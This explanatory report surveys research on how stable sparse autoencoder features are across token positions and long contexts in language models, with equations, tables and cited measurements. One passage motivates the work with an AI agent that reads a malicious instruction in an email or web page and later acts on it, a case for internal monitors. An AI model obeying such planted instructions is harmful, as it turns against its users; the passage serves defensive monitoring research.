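# Stability of sparse autoencoder features across token positions and long contexts

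## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what stability means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into interpretable parts, called features. One feature might respond to French text, another to discussion of plant biology. For each word the model processes, the SAE identifies a few active features. The standard design handles each word separately, so it does not guarantee that a feature will stay active while the subject lasts, behave the same way at different positions in the text, or still work in texts longer than those in the SAE's training data.

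### From text to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has one vector (a list of numbers), called the hidden state, for every token position. The hidden states discussed here come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A hidden state has 768 numbers in Pythia-160M, a small open model common in SAE experiments, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The model computes each hidden state only from the current token and the tokens before it, so the vector at the tenth word of a sentence can hold a good deal of information about the first nine.

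The raw numbers are hard to interpret directly. An SAE re-expresses them using a much larger dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. For a hidden state $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. Its matrix has one row per feature, and multiplying that row by the hidden state gives the feature's score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero. The remaining scores are the activations, and feature $j$ is active when $f_j(x) > 0$. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which adds the active features together to approximate the original vector. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what feature $j$ contributes; scaled to length one, it is the feature's decoder direction, $d_j$. Training keeps both the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$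 and the number of active features small.

SAEs limit that number in several ways. Early SAEs add a penalty on the size of the activations. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations at each token and discard the rest, so a comma gets as many features as a technical term. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch instead. For $n$ tokens, they keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across the batch, so $k$ becomes the average number of active features per token. In their experiments, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than eighty. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, because otherwise a token's features would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

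*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a budget of 20 active features and a dictionary of 16,384, so roughly one feature in 800 is active at a typical token.

A sparse autoencoder with a large dictionary can increase sparsity by making its features narrow. A general feature may then stop firing on tokens that have a more specific feature, which is called feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a model trained on children's stories: a feature for female names and pronouns stopped firing on "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to contain a separate "Lily" feature. Someone following the general feature through a story about Lily would see it switch off at every "Lily", although the model still treats Lily as a girl.

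Their Matryoshka SAE counters this by nesting dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. The loss adds up the reconstruction error for each size $m$, using only the first $m$ features:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \big\| x - \big(W^{\text{dec}}_{0:m}\, f_{0:m}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}\big) \big\|^2,$$

plus a small auxiliary term. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the hidden state without help from the narrower features, which pushes its features to be general and to cover "Lily" along with everyone else. The cost is a slightly worse reconstruction overall.

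In both BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, the encoder's input is still the hidden state at a single token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that the usual training objective amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent.

### One sentence, two features

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." Suppose each word is one token and the dictionary contains a feature for plant biology and another for plural nouns.

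The plant-biology feature gets a high score at "Photosynthesis", as expected from the word alone. The next few words are not botanical. The SAE has no memory of its own, so if the feature is still active at "by", the model must have carried information forward from the first word in its hidden state, where the encoder detected it. The plural-noun feature fires at "plants" and should be off again at "convert". Ideally, the plant-biology feature is active on all eleven words and the plural-noun feature only on "plants".

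Suppose instead that the plant-biology feature drops to zero at "by". The model may still represent the topic. Only about twenty features can be active at once, so features for the current word may have displaced the topic feature while the hidden state still points partly in its direction. Luo and colleagues measure how far the hidden state extends along the feature's decoder direction with the projection $p_j = d_j^{\top} x$. The activation can be zero when the projection is not, so anyone claiming that a feature "switched off" should say which of the two went to zero.

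### Four meanings of "stable"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and a feature can have one without the others.

Persistence is the degree to which a feature, or the signal along its decoder direction, remains after the token that activated it. Researchers measure it at a given lag, the number of tokens between the two positions being compared. Persistence is not always desirable. For example, a plural-noun feature would identify plural nouns poorly if it stayed active for the rest of the sentence.

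A feature can also be stable in the sense that it responds the same way to the same content wherever that content appears. One can test this by placing a passage near the start of a long text and again near the end, with comparable text before it each time, since the hidden state also depends on the preceding text. Some features fail this test because they track position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined features in Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. It correlated the projection of the hidden state onto each feature's decoder direction with the distance from the start of the input, from the last newline and from the last full stop. For each distance, there was a clear group of outlier features that tracked it. A feature whose activation rises steadily from the start of a document changes very little between neighbouring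 tokens, so it can look highly persistent while carrying no information about the subject.

Sun and colleagues also found features that stay active over long chunks of text but seem to stand for different things in different texts. In one passage, a pair of features in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's hidden states along each feature's direction and asked a language model which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The language model gave an uncertain answer about 4% of the time when the examples came from the same passage and 71% of the time when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pair may still encode some general property that nobody has been able to name. Either way, a label based on one document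 would be misleading for the next, even if the feature stays active for a long time.

Context length raises a separate issue, because an SAE's training activations come from token sequences of some fixed maximum size, called its training context length. This is often short, such as 128 tokens for the BatchTopK SAEs described above and 256 for the SAE of Luo and colleagues. Beyond that length, the hidden states may differ in kind from those in the SAE's training data. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines an SAE for GPT-2 small with a training context length of 128. It attributes the SAE's poorer performance beyond 128 tokens to missing positional features, which are features whose activation depends on a token's position. GPT-2 adds a distinct vector for each absolute position, and the SAE had no features for positions absent from its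 training. Models that encode position differently need to be tested separately.

The last meaning is reproducibility across training runs, or whether a second SAE trained on the same data from another random seed contains the same feature. Often the second SAE lacks it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in one dictionary of 131,000. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) call this property "feature stability" in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, but a feature that is stable in their sense need not last beyond a single token.

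This report covers persistence, position and length. Reproducibility is a check on all three. If a long-lasting topic feature appears in one training run of the autoencoder but has no counterpart in the next, its behaviour is weak evidence about how the language model itself represents topics.

### Why single tokens may not be enough

Much of what people want to know about a model's internal state applies to a stretch of text. A topic lasts for paragraphs, and a chatbot may keep up a persona for a whole conversation. Luo and colleagues describe a higher-stakes case, in which an AI agent reads an email or web page that contains a malicious instruction, reasons for hundreds of tokens, and only then acts on it. A monitor that inspects the hidden state at the moment of action needs a signal that has lasted until then.

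A monitor that logged every feature that fired along the way would catch the instruction if some feature fired on its wording, and that may be enough for some purposes. But the log would not show whether the model still represents the instruction at the later point, and a topic or persona may have no single word that identifies it.

Broad labels on ordinary features may also be misleading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures how strongly the activation of top-ranked candidate "reasoning" features concentrates on a small set of tokens. Between 30% and 78% of these features scored above 0.5, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Such a feature may be closer to a detector of a few characteristic words than of reasoning.

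### Slowness as a hypothesis

The idea of looking for signals that change slowly comes from research on vision. Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed a learning rule for a network exposed to sequences of moving patterns. The network learned to respond to a pattern regardless of its position on the retina. Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, developed a general algorithm that extracts many slowly varying signals and ranks them by how slowly they vary. A simple model of the visual system using this algorithm learned to ignore changes in an object's position, size or rotation, but did worse when it had to learn several of these at once.

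Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, sets out the reasoning. The light that falls on one receptor in the eye changes with every small eye movement, while the objects in view change over seconds. A quantity computed from the receptors that nevertheless varies slowly is therefore likely to reflect the objects. Formally, one looks for output signals $y_j(t)$ that minimise the average squared rate of change, $\langle \dot{y}_j^2 \rangle$, subject to

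$$\langle y_j \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_k\, y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } k < j.$$

The constraints exclude trivial solutions. Requiring unit variance rules out a constant output, which would be perfectly slow but carry no information. The last condition stops the outputs from duplicating one another. Each output must also depend on the input at a single moment. Otherwise one could get slow outputs by averaging the input over time, which *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a page from the neuroinformatics institute at Ruhr University Bochum, calls "cheap but useless".

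An ordinary SAE encoder satisfies that restriction because it processes one hidden state at a time. A dictionary that carries a running average of its activations from token to token violates it. The averaging itself makes the values smooth, so their smoothness is not evidence of anything in the text.

In language, the tokens correspond to the receptors and the topic to the objects. The hypothesis is that features that persist across tokens tend to reflect higher-level properties of a text, while features that turn on and off quickly tend to reflect wording and grammar. This is plausible, but *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) shows how it can fail, using short videos of a moving dot against a noisy background. Predictive training methods learned where the dot was when the noise changed with every frame, but not when the noise stayed fixed within each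 video. The paper shows that they failed because a network can completely satisfy the training objective by copying the fixed background and ignoring the dot.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found the same failure in footage of a real pendulum with added noise, and more or longer recordings did not fix it. They attribute the failure to the comparisons used in training. The standard objective trains the network to distinguish a frame's true continuation from frames of other recordings, and a fixed background, such as dust on the lens, perfectly identifies each recording. When they drew the comparison frames from the same recording, the background no longer helped and the network recovered the pendulum's angle.

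Text also contains noise that stays constant, since a document's formatting, language and source website can all persist from the first token to the last. Gulati and Nemenman's remedy discourages the network from encoding whatever stays constant within a recording. It does not transfer easily to text, because the topic also stays constant within many documents. With a pendulum, we know beforehand that the fixed part is noise, but in text it may be the subject or only the page template, and slowness alone is not enough to tell which.

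## Why ordinary features switch on and off within a passage

A topic feature from a standard SAE will probably show gaps when plotted across a page of text, partly because it uses some of the sparsity budget at every token where it is active. If the budget is 20 active features per token, a 200-token passage has room for about 4,000 activations. A topic feature that stays active throughout uses 200 of them, or 5%, while a feature for plural nouns might need only five or six. Features for the passage's language, style and speaker may also need to stay active just as long as the topic feature.

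The benefit of activating the topic feature depends on how much error it removes at each token. In the simplest case, its decoder direction is at right angles to those of the other active features, and leaving it out adds the square of its activation to the error. If the topic contributes 3 units to the hidden state at every token, the feature removes 9 units of squared error each time, while a word-specific feature with an activation of 10 removes 100. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE therefore drops the topic feature wherever enough other features exceed 3. If a trained BatchTopK SAE has a fixed threshold of 3, a topic signal that varies between 2.8 and 3.2 will turn the feature on and off although the topic has hardly changed.

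The older SAEs, which penalise the size of activations, behave in much the same way. For a feature at right angles to the rest, with projection $p$ and penalty $\lambda$, the best activation $a$ minimises $(p-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which gives

$$a = \max\left(0,\; p - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

Every projection below $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. A weak signal that lasts for the whole passage can therefore disappear from the activations entirely, even if its total contribution over 200 tokens is large. The exception is a signal common to all texts, which the decoder's constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$ can supply without adding to the sparsity penalty.

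### An objective that ignores order

Lubana and colleagues make a more general argument from the form of the training objective. Writing $f_t$ for the activations at token $t$ and $R$ for the sparsity penalty, an SAE minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda R(f_t) \Big).$$

Each term involves a single token. One could shuffle all the tokens in the training data and the total would be the same.

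Statisticians often read an objective of this kind as a search for the most probable explanation of some data. The squared error measures how well the explanation fits, and the penalty stands for a prior, meaning what one assumes about the activations before seeing any hidden states. Adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the prior for a whole text is

$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(f_t)\big).$$

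The prior is a product of separate factors that all have the same form, so a feature's activations on different tokens are independent under it. For example, the plant-biology feature is no more likely to be active on the tenth token if it was active on the previous nine.

A corollary concerns the number of active features at each token, $\|f_t\|_0$. It too is independent from token to token, with the same distribution at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth. Even for a BatchTopK SAE, where the number varies, nothing in the prior makes it larger late in a text. (Strictly, a fixed total for each batch makes its tokens compete for places, so they are not quite independent. Lubana and colleagues get an exact product by treating the limit as a penalty.)

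A standard SAE can still have persistent features, because the data can outweigh the prior. The encoder is also a fixed function of the hidden state, so similar hidden states get similar feature scores. But training does not reward continuity. If one feature could cover a whole passage, and a relay of ten features could cover it with the same error and the same number of active features per token, the two solutions would score equally in training.

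### How hidden states change along a text

The independence assumption is a problem only if real hidden states violate it. Lubana and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model from Meta, using text from the Pile, a large public collection.

They began with intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which hidden states vary. They took the hidden states at the same position $t$ in $M$ different texts, scaled each to length one, and computed

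$$\hat{d}(t) = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big(x_{t,i}^{\top}\, x_{t,j}\big)^2 \right]^{-1}.$$

The estimate is 1 if the hidden states all point the same way and about 50 if they are spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in both models.

Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts per token, which would conflict with constant sparsity. The estimate alone doesn't show such growth, because it measures variety across texts. If each hidden state contained exactly one feature, drawn from 400 equally likely perpendicular ones, the estimate would be 400, but a sparsity budget of one would still be enough. The estimate may rise because the openings of documents are more alike than their middles.

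The second measurement was autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In both models, the similarity at a given lag, such as ten tokens, depended on where in the text it was measured. The sequence of hidden states was therefore not stationary, meaning that its statistics changed with position.

The "stationary surrogate" used for comparison is two different constructions. The one for intrinsic dimension randomly reorders the hidden states within each text, which keeps every vector but removes any link to position. The resulting curve was nearly flat, and its small wobbles show how much variation to expect by chance, so the rise in the real data is meaningful. The one for autocorrelation replaces every similarity with the average at its lag. It is flat by construction, so it shows what a stationary sequence would look like but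 provides no estimate of chance variation. Someone repeating the test would want such an estimate, for instance from resampling the texts.

Both surrogates alter numbers the model has already produced. The shuffled control that Luo and colleagues use instead changes the text the model reads, by combining sentences from different documents, so the hidden states are different from the start.

Lubana and colleagues measured how much of a hidden state can be reconstructed by adding up multiples of earlier ones. With a context of 500 tokens, this accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of that is due to chance, since 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of a vector on average. Lubana and colleagues plot a random-directions baseline next to their result. They also fitted the multiples to the hidden state being reconstructed, so 80% is an upper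 limit on what a linear prediction from those tokens could achieve. A version of their own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, that could use only a learned combination of earlier tokens explained between 29% and 40%, depending on the type of text. Even these lower figures suggest that hidden states at different tokens are not independent.

### Nearby hidden states, different features

If neighbouring hidden states overlap so much, one might expect their active features to overlap too. Lubana and colleagues give a reason why they may not, which they call support switching. (The support is the set of active features.)

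Suppose the hidden state moves along an arc of the unit circle as a passage goes on. The dictionary has feature A at 0° and feature B at 45°, and the SAE can activate only one feature per token. The best choice is the feature onto which the hidden state has the larger projection.

| Hidden state at | Projection on A | Projection on B | Active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.82 | A |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.91 | A |
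| 25° | 0.91 | 0.94 | B |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.98 | B |

Between 20° and 25° the hidden state barely moves, and its projection on A falls only from 0.94 to 0.91, but the activation of A falls from 0.94 to zero. The two points therefore share no active features. Switching still gives the better reconstruction, because keeping A at 25° would raise the squared error from 0.12 to 0.18. With a budget of two active features, features at 0° and 90° could rebuild every point on the arc exactly, and neither would have to switch off in between.

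Lubana and colleagues formalize this in Proposition 4.2 of their preprint. Suppose the hidden states around some point fill a smooth surface of dimension $m$, and an SAE with $K$ active features reconstructs them with low error. If $K$ is less than $m$, some hidden states in that neighbourhood must have different active features from others. This is because, as long as the same $K$ features are active, the decoder can only produce points in a flat region of $K$ dimensions, which cannot cover a surface of higher dimension. The proposition also allows $K = m$, the case of the arc, but the proof covers only $K < m$. On the arc, features switch because the curve bends away from any single direction.

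The proposition does not establish how often this happens in practice. That depends on whether the surface around a typical hidden state has more dimensions than the budget, say 20, which nobody has shown. The intrinsic dimension above is a different quantity because it describes the overall spread of hidden states from many texts. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, does not use this proposition in its argument about independence and constant sparsity.

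The activations themselves provide more direct evidence. Lubana and colleagues split the hidden states of short stories into a slow part, made up of roughly the lowest tenth of frequencies, and a fast part with about the same energy. They compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with the pattern in the SAE activations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A BatchTopK SAE scored 0.35 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part, and TopK and penalty-based SAEs scored almost the same. Standard SAEs thus represent the fast part of the signal more strongly but keep some of the slow part.

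They also used 50 stories with labelled events, written by GPT-5. After subtracting the average activation, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations at pairs of tokens. For the BatchTopK SAE, it averaged about 0.12 within an event and 0.01 across events, so tokens from the same event were only slightly more similar than tokens from different events. When they clustered a story's tokens by SAE activations, the tokens mostly grouped by word. For example, one "and" was placed near another from a different part of the story.

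These results come from layers about halfway through each model, and both the balance and the amount of flicker may differ at other layers. When Lubana and colleagues applied their own method at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the way through, the part predictable from context no longer dominated. They suggest that late layers discard context the model does not need to predict the next word. If so, the independence assumption may suit those layers reasonably well.

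### A steady weak signal or a few strong ones

Bhalla and colleagues complain that SAEs often recover only noisy or highly local concepts. Labels can hide this problem. A feature labelled "AI agency" may fire at seemingly random positions in texts about AI agency. The label looks right because the feature's top examples all share that subject, but it does not explain why the feature is active at one word and inactive at the next. On this view, the concept applies equally to the whole text, and the feature is active only where it happens to reduce reconstruction error enough to offset the sparsity penalty.

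One proposed remedy is to let the encoder use earlier tokens. A feature for English text would fire once, when the language becomes clear. The encoder would then suppress it, and the decoder would keep adding its contribution until something changed, such as the text switching to Cantonese. Active features would record only what is new at each token, leaving more of the limited number of activations for everything else. But an autoencoder with this much freedom could carry out complicated computations across tokens, which might be as hard to interpret as the original model.

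The switching may also reflect real differences in what the model stores at each token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that conceptual features commonly fire at scattered positions across a context. They use this observation to motivate training an SAE on the average hidden state of a conversational turn, but they do not count how often it happens. They cite earlier work that would explain it. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the hidden state at a full stop contains summary information about the preceding sentence, and Geva and colleagues found that information about a person or place with a long name gathers at the last token of the name. A language model can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions, so it does not need to store the topic at every word. If it stores the topic mainly at full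 stops and names, a topic feature that fires only there accurately reflects where the topic is stored.

The success of averaging does not show whether a topic signal is present throughout a passage or only at some tokens. Over 200 tokens, a signal of 3 at every token has the same average as a signal of 30 at 20 tokens and zero at the rest.

### What would tell them apart

Tokens where the feature is inactive but the topic continues can distinguish the two explanations. At these tokens, the hidden state's projection onto the feature's decoder direction should stay above its usual level if the sparsity penalty turned the feature off, but return to that level if the model stored the topic elsewhere.

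Existing results favour the first explanation but don't prove it. Luo and colleagues found that after a feature fires, the projection on its direction stays above average for some time, and for longer in natural documents than in the shuffled control. But their average covers all later tokens, including those where the feature fires again, so a feature that fired strongly at every full stop and not at all in between could produce the same result.

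In a second experiment, which bears more directly on this question, they added a weighted copy of earlier activations to the SAE's reconstruction of a later token. This removed part of the remaining error, while activations from shuffled documents did not. At a lag of one token, most of the fitted weights were positive, so the part the SAE missed tended to lie along the same directions as the features that had just been active. Some of the persistent signal is therefore present in the hidden state but missing from the SAE's output. However, the result is a total over the whole dictionary, so it does not show which features are affected.

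For a single feature $j$, one can restrict the comparison to the gaps:

$$G_j(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \,\big|\, f_j^{(t)} > 0,\; f_j^{(t+\tau)} = 0\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[p_j \,\big|\, f_j = 0,\ \text{unrelated texts}\big].$$

The first term is the average projection $\tau$ tokens after the feature fired, counting only tokens where it is inactive. The second is the average projection at inactive tokens in texts on other subjects. Both terms must exclude active tokens. Inactive tokens have low projections to begin with, so comparing them with an average over all tokens would hide a real signal. Matching the two sets by word is also sensible, since an inactive "the" is best compared with "the" in other texts.

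A clearly positive $G_j$ means the signal is still there, but another feature may have taken over, as B did from A on the arc. One way to check is to measure how much of the reconstruction error lies along the feature's direction, $d_j^{\top}(x - \hat{x})$. Another is to lower the activation threshold of the same SAE and see whether the gaps fill in. Retraining with a larger budget is a less clean test because the new dictionary may have no matching feature.

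| Cause of the gap | Projection in the gap | Error along the feature's direction | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature was too weak to keep its place | Raised | Raised | Gaps fill in |
| Another feature took over | Raised | Small | Depends on how the encoder scores the two features |
| The model stores the topic at other tokens | Near its usual level | Near its usual level | Gaps mostly remain |

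If the third row describes a feature, that feature should also fire on full stops, line breaks or the ends of names far more often than expected from how common those tokens are in the text. A single dictionary may well contain features of all these kinds, so each feature has to be tested separately.

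## Checking the autoencoder at every position and length to be studied

The comparisons above make sense only at tokens where the SAE works. If it reconstructs hidden states well at token 100 and badly at token 1,000, a topic feature that fades in between may have faded because the SAE failed. So the first step is to plot the SAE's performance at every position the study will use, before looking at any single feature.

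### Three curves against position

The first curve is reconstruction error. Raw squared error grows wherever hidden states are larger, so one divides it by the variance at the same position:

$$\mathrm{FVU}(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_t - \bar{x}_t\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ over many texts. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting $\bar{x}_t$.

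The second curve is the number of active features. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty or a fixed threshold, a sudden rise often means that the hidden states no longer resemble the training data. A TopK SAE, however, activates about $k$ features for any input, so its curve stays flat even if the wrong features are active.

The third curve is added language-model loss. One runs the model with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the hidden states at one layer, then subtracts the model's ordinary loss:

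$$\Delta L(t) = L_t(\hat{x}) - L_t(x).$$

$L_t$ is the cross-entropy at position $t$, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The subtraction is necessary because models usually predict better later in a text, with more context. If every position is reconstructed, the loss at token 1,000 also includes the effects of errors in the 999 earlier reconstructions, which the model reads through attention. Replacing the hidden state at only one position isolates the effect of the error there.

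The choice of texts can distort all three curves. If the sample mixes short and long documents, only the long ones reach the later positions, so the curve partly reflects the difference between news articles and books. It is safer to use only documents that reach the last position studied, and to start each at a random point so that the first token is not always part of a headline. It also helps to plot the model's own loss without the SAE. If that loss rises at long context lengths, the language model itself does not handle those lengths well, and the SAE may not be the cause of the problem.

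### The first token and other outliers

The first token usually differs sharply from the rest of the plot. In many language models, its hidden state is far larger than any other, because attention heads tend to attend to it when no other token provides useful information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If every text begins with the same start-of-text marker, the hidden state there is also identical in every text, because it depends on no other token. Its variance is then zero, so the FVU at that position is undefined.

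Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far such outliers dominate the hidden states of ten models. In middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They then recalculated that share without the first token, and again without any of the special tokens that a tokenizer adds. These are their results for texts of up to 128 tokens:

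| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The common practice of leaving out the first token therefore works for GPT-2 and Llama but hardly helps with Pythia or Qwen, which have outliers elsewhere. Even with Llama, it reduced the share only from 98% to 91% when Delisle and Tan ran the model without its start-of-text marker.

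A more general filter removes tokens whose hidden states exceed a size cutoff. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, filters extremely large hidden states out of the training data. The team found them most often in two of the smaller models, especially at the first token. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size on one of these models, Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8% of tokens, or about one per 128-token context. This reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing, so the cutoff needs to be checked at each layer.

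There are two reasons to leave these tokens out. First, an SAE trained on filtered data has not been trained on them. On unfiltered text, the Qwen-Scope dictionaries at layer 7 had an FVU slightly above 1, which means they reconstructed hidden states less accurately than simply using the average hidden state would have. Second, even when an SAE has been trained on outliers, most features active at an outlier token are probably there to rebuild the outlier. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained for three models, about 63 of the 64 active features at such a token pointed partly along the dominant direction. If one of these features is inactive at the next token, that isn't evidence of how long its usual subject lasts.

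Outliers also distort the overall error. If the dominant direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where the content error covers every other direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the content variance unexplained. It is best to plot the content error next to the total.

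Leaving out a token here means excluding it from the averages while keeping it in the model's input. Deleting the first token from the input would make the second token the first, and it might well become an outlier itself.

### How SAEs for GPT-2 small failed after 128 tokens

The need for such plots became clear in 2024, when two researchers measured the same SAEs for GPT-2 small and got very different results. The SAEs had been trained with a context length of 128 tokens. Their creator had tested them at that length, while the other researcher had used longer sequences. Restricting the test to 128 tokens removed the disagreement.

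A follow-up study ran 100,000 tokens of web text through the model in contexts of 1,024 tokens. Up to position 128, the reconstruction error and the number of active features were reasonable at every layer. Beyond that, both rose sharply, as did the added language-model loss. The problem was worst in the early layers, roughly 1 to 4. The hidden states were slightly smaller at late positions, so their size does not explain the failure.

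At first the researchers looked only at positions that were powers of two, and the SAEs at every layer seemed to fail right after position 128. When they plotted every position, they found that SAEs at the last layer worked until about token 200, while the one at layer 0 worked only up to its training length.

An SAE for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, did not fail in this way. The researchers offered two explanations, one of which is that the models represent position differently. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the hidden state, and the training data of an SAE trained on 128-token sequences doesn't include the vector for position 129. Pythia uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to position. This makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens and adds nothing to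 the hidden state.

The other explanation is the training data. The Pythia SAE was trained on sequences of varying length, with the shorter ones padded at the front, and the GPT-2 SAEs were not. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because sequences of up to 128 tokens don't contain GPT-2's vector for position 129, however they are padded. Training on longer sequences would supply that vector, as one of the researchers pointed out. But the two sets of SAEs differed in both respects, and nobody in that exchange changed one while holding the other fixed.

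Missing position vectors are also less clearly the cause of failure in later layers. Hidden states at layer 0 are about a tenth as large as those in later layers, so the position vector is a small part of what a later SAE receives. A participant in the discussion suggested testing this directly by subtracting the position vector before the SAE and adding it back afterwards. If the error past position 128 goes away, the vector was the cause.

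*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a later forum post, provides indirect evidence that position still matters in those layers. It plots the average activation of SAE features at 1,024 positions in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. The average rises and falls about twice along the text in most layers, but about four times in layers 1 to 3. This pattern disappeared when the author set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them. Both changes also worsened the model's predictions, so they affected more than the position signal, and the author did not test whether the pattern causes reconstruction errors.

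### Positional features in layer 0

The study of GPT-2 small's layer 0 mentioned earlier gives the clearest account of what goes wrong. The hidden state there is the sum of a vector $e_v$ for the token and a vector $u_t$ for its position. The researchers could therefore generate every possible input to the SAE by combining each token in the vocabulary with each position, and see which of the two a feature responded to.

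They gave every feature a position score. One averages the feature's activation over all tokens at each position, then takes the highest of these averages:

$$s_j = \max_{t}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{v}\; f_j(e_v + u_t).$$

A feature that fires at position 40 whatever the token scores highly, while a feature for a particular word scores close to zero because it is inactive on nearly every other token. Only about 50 of the 24,576 features had substantial scores. Their activations varied little from token to token, so they were responding to position, and position and meaning were almost entirely separate.

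Each positional feature covered a limited stretch of text. Before the SAE set low values to zero, the feature's score roughly followed a sine wave across positions. The wave rose above zero only once in the first 128 positions, which produced a single bump. The first few positions had their own features, sometimes several per position, while later positions shared them. Neighbouring position vectors are very similar, so a separate feature for each would be a poor use of a limited sparsity budget.

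Past position 128, features for much earlier positions began to fire again. Up to the training length, the same token reliably activated the same word features, but beyond it their activations became noisy and unrelated features fired too. One feature that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fired on the word fragment "leep" late in the text. The reconstruction error was larger than that of a random vector of similar size.

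Missing positional features are only part of the explanation. The researchers point out that the SAE also never learned to ignore the new position vectors. An encoder has to pick out each feature while many others point in similar directions, and it learned to do this only for the position vectors in its training data. A new position vector can therefore push an unrelated feature's score above zero. This is a bigger problem for a persistence study than poor reconstruction, because a topic feature can seem to reappear late in a document when the text has not returned to the topic.

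The position score relies on listing every possible input, which is possible at layer 0 but not at later layers, where hidden states depend on the whole preceding text. The score also does not compare positions with one another, so a feature that is equally active at every token in every text would get a high score even though it contains no information about position.

### Position signals in models with rotary encoding

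Rotary encoding removes the position vectors, but the model can still compute a token's position in the text and store it in the hidden state. Sun and colleagues found that some frequently active ("dense") features in Gemma-2-2B, which uses rotary encoding, track position.

The researchers used 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens and Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. They counted a feature as position-tracking if its projection had a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context. Features that track position in the sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the context appeared throughout the model. One paragraph-tracking feature hardly reacted when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, so it seems to follow real paragraph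 boundaries rather than the newline character.

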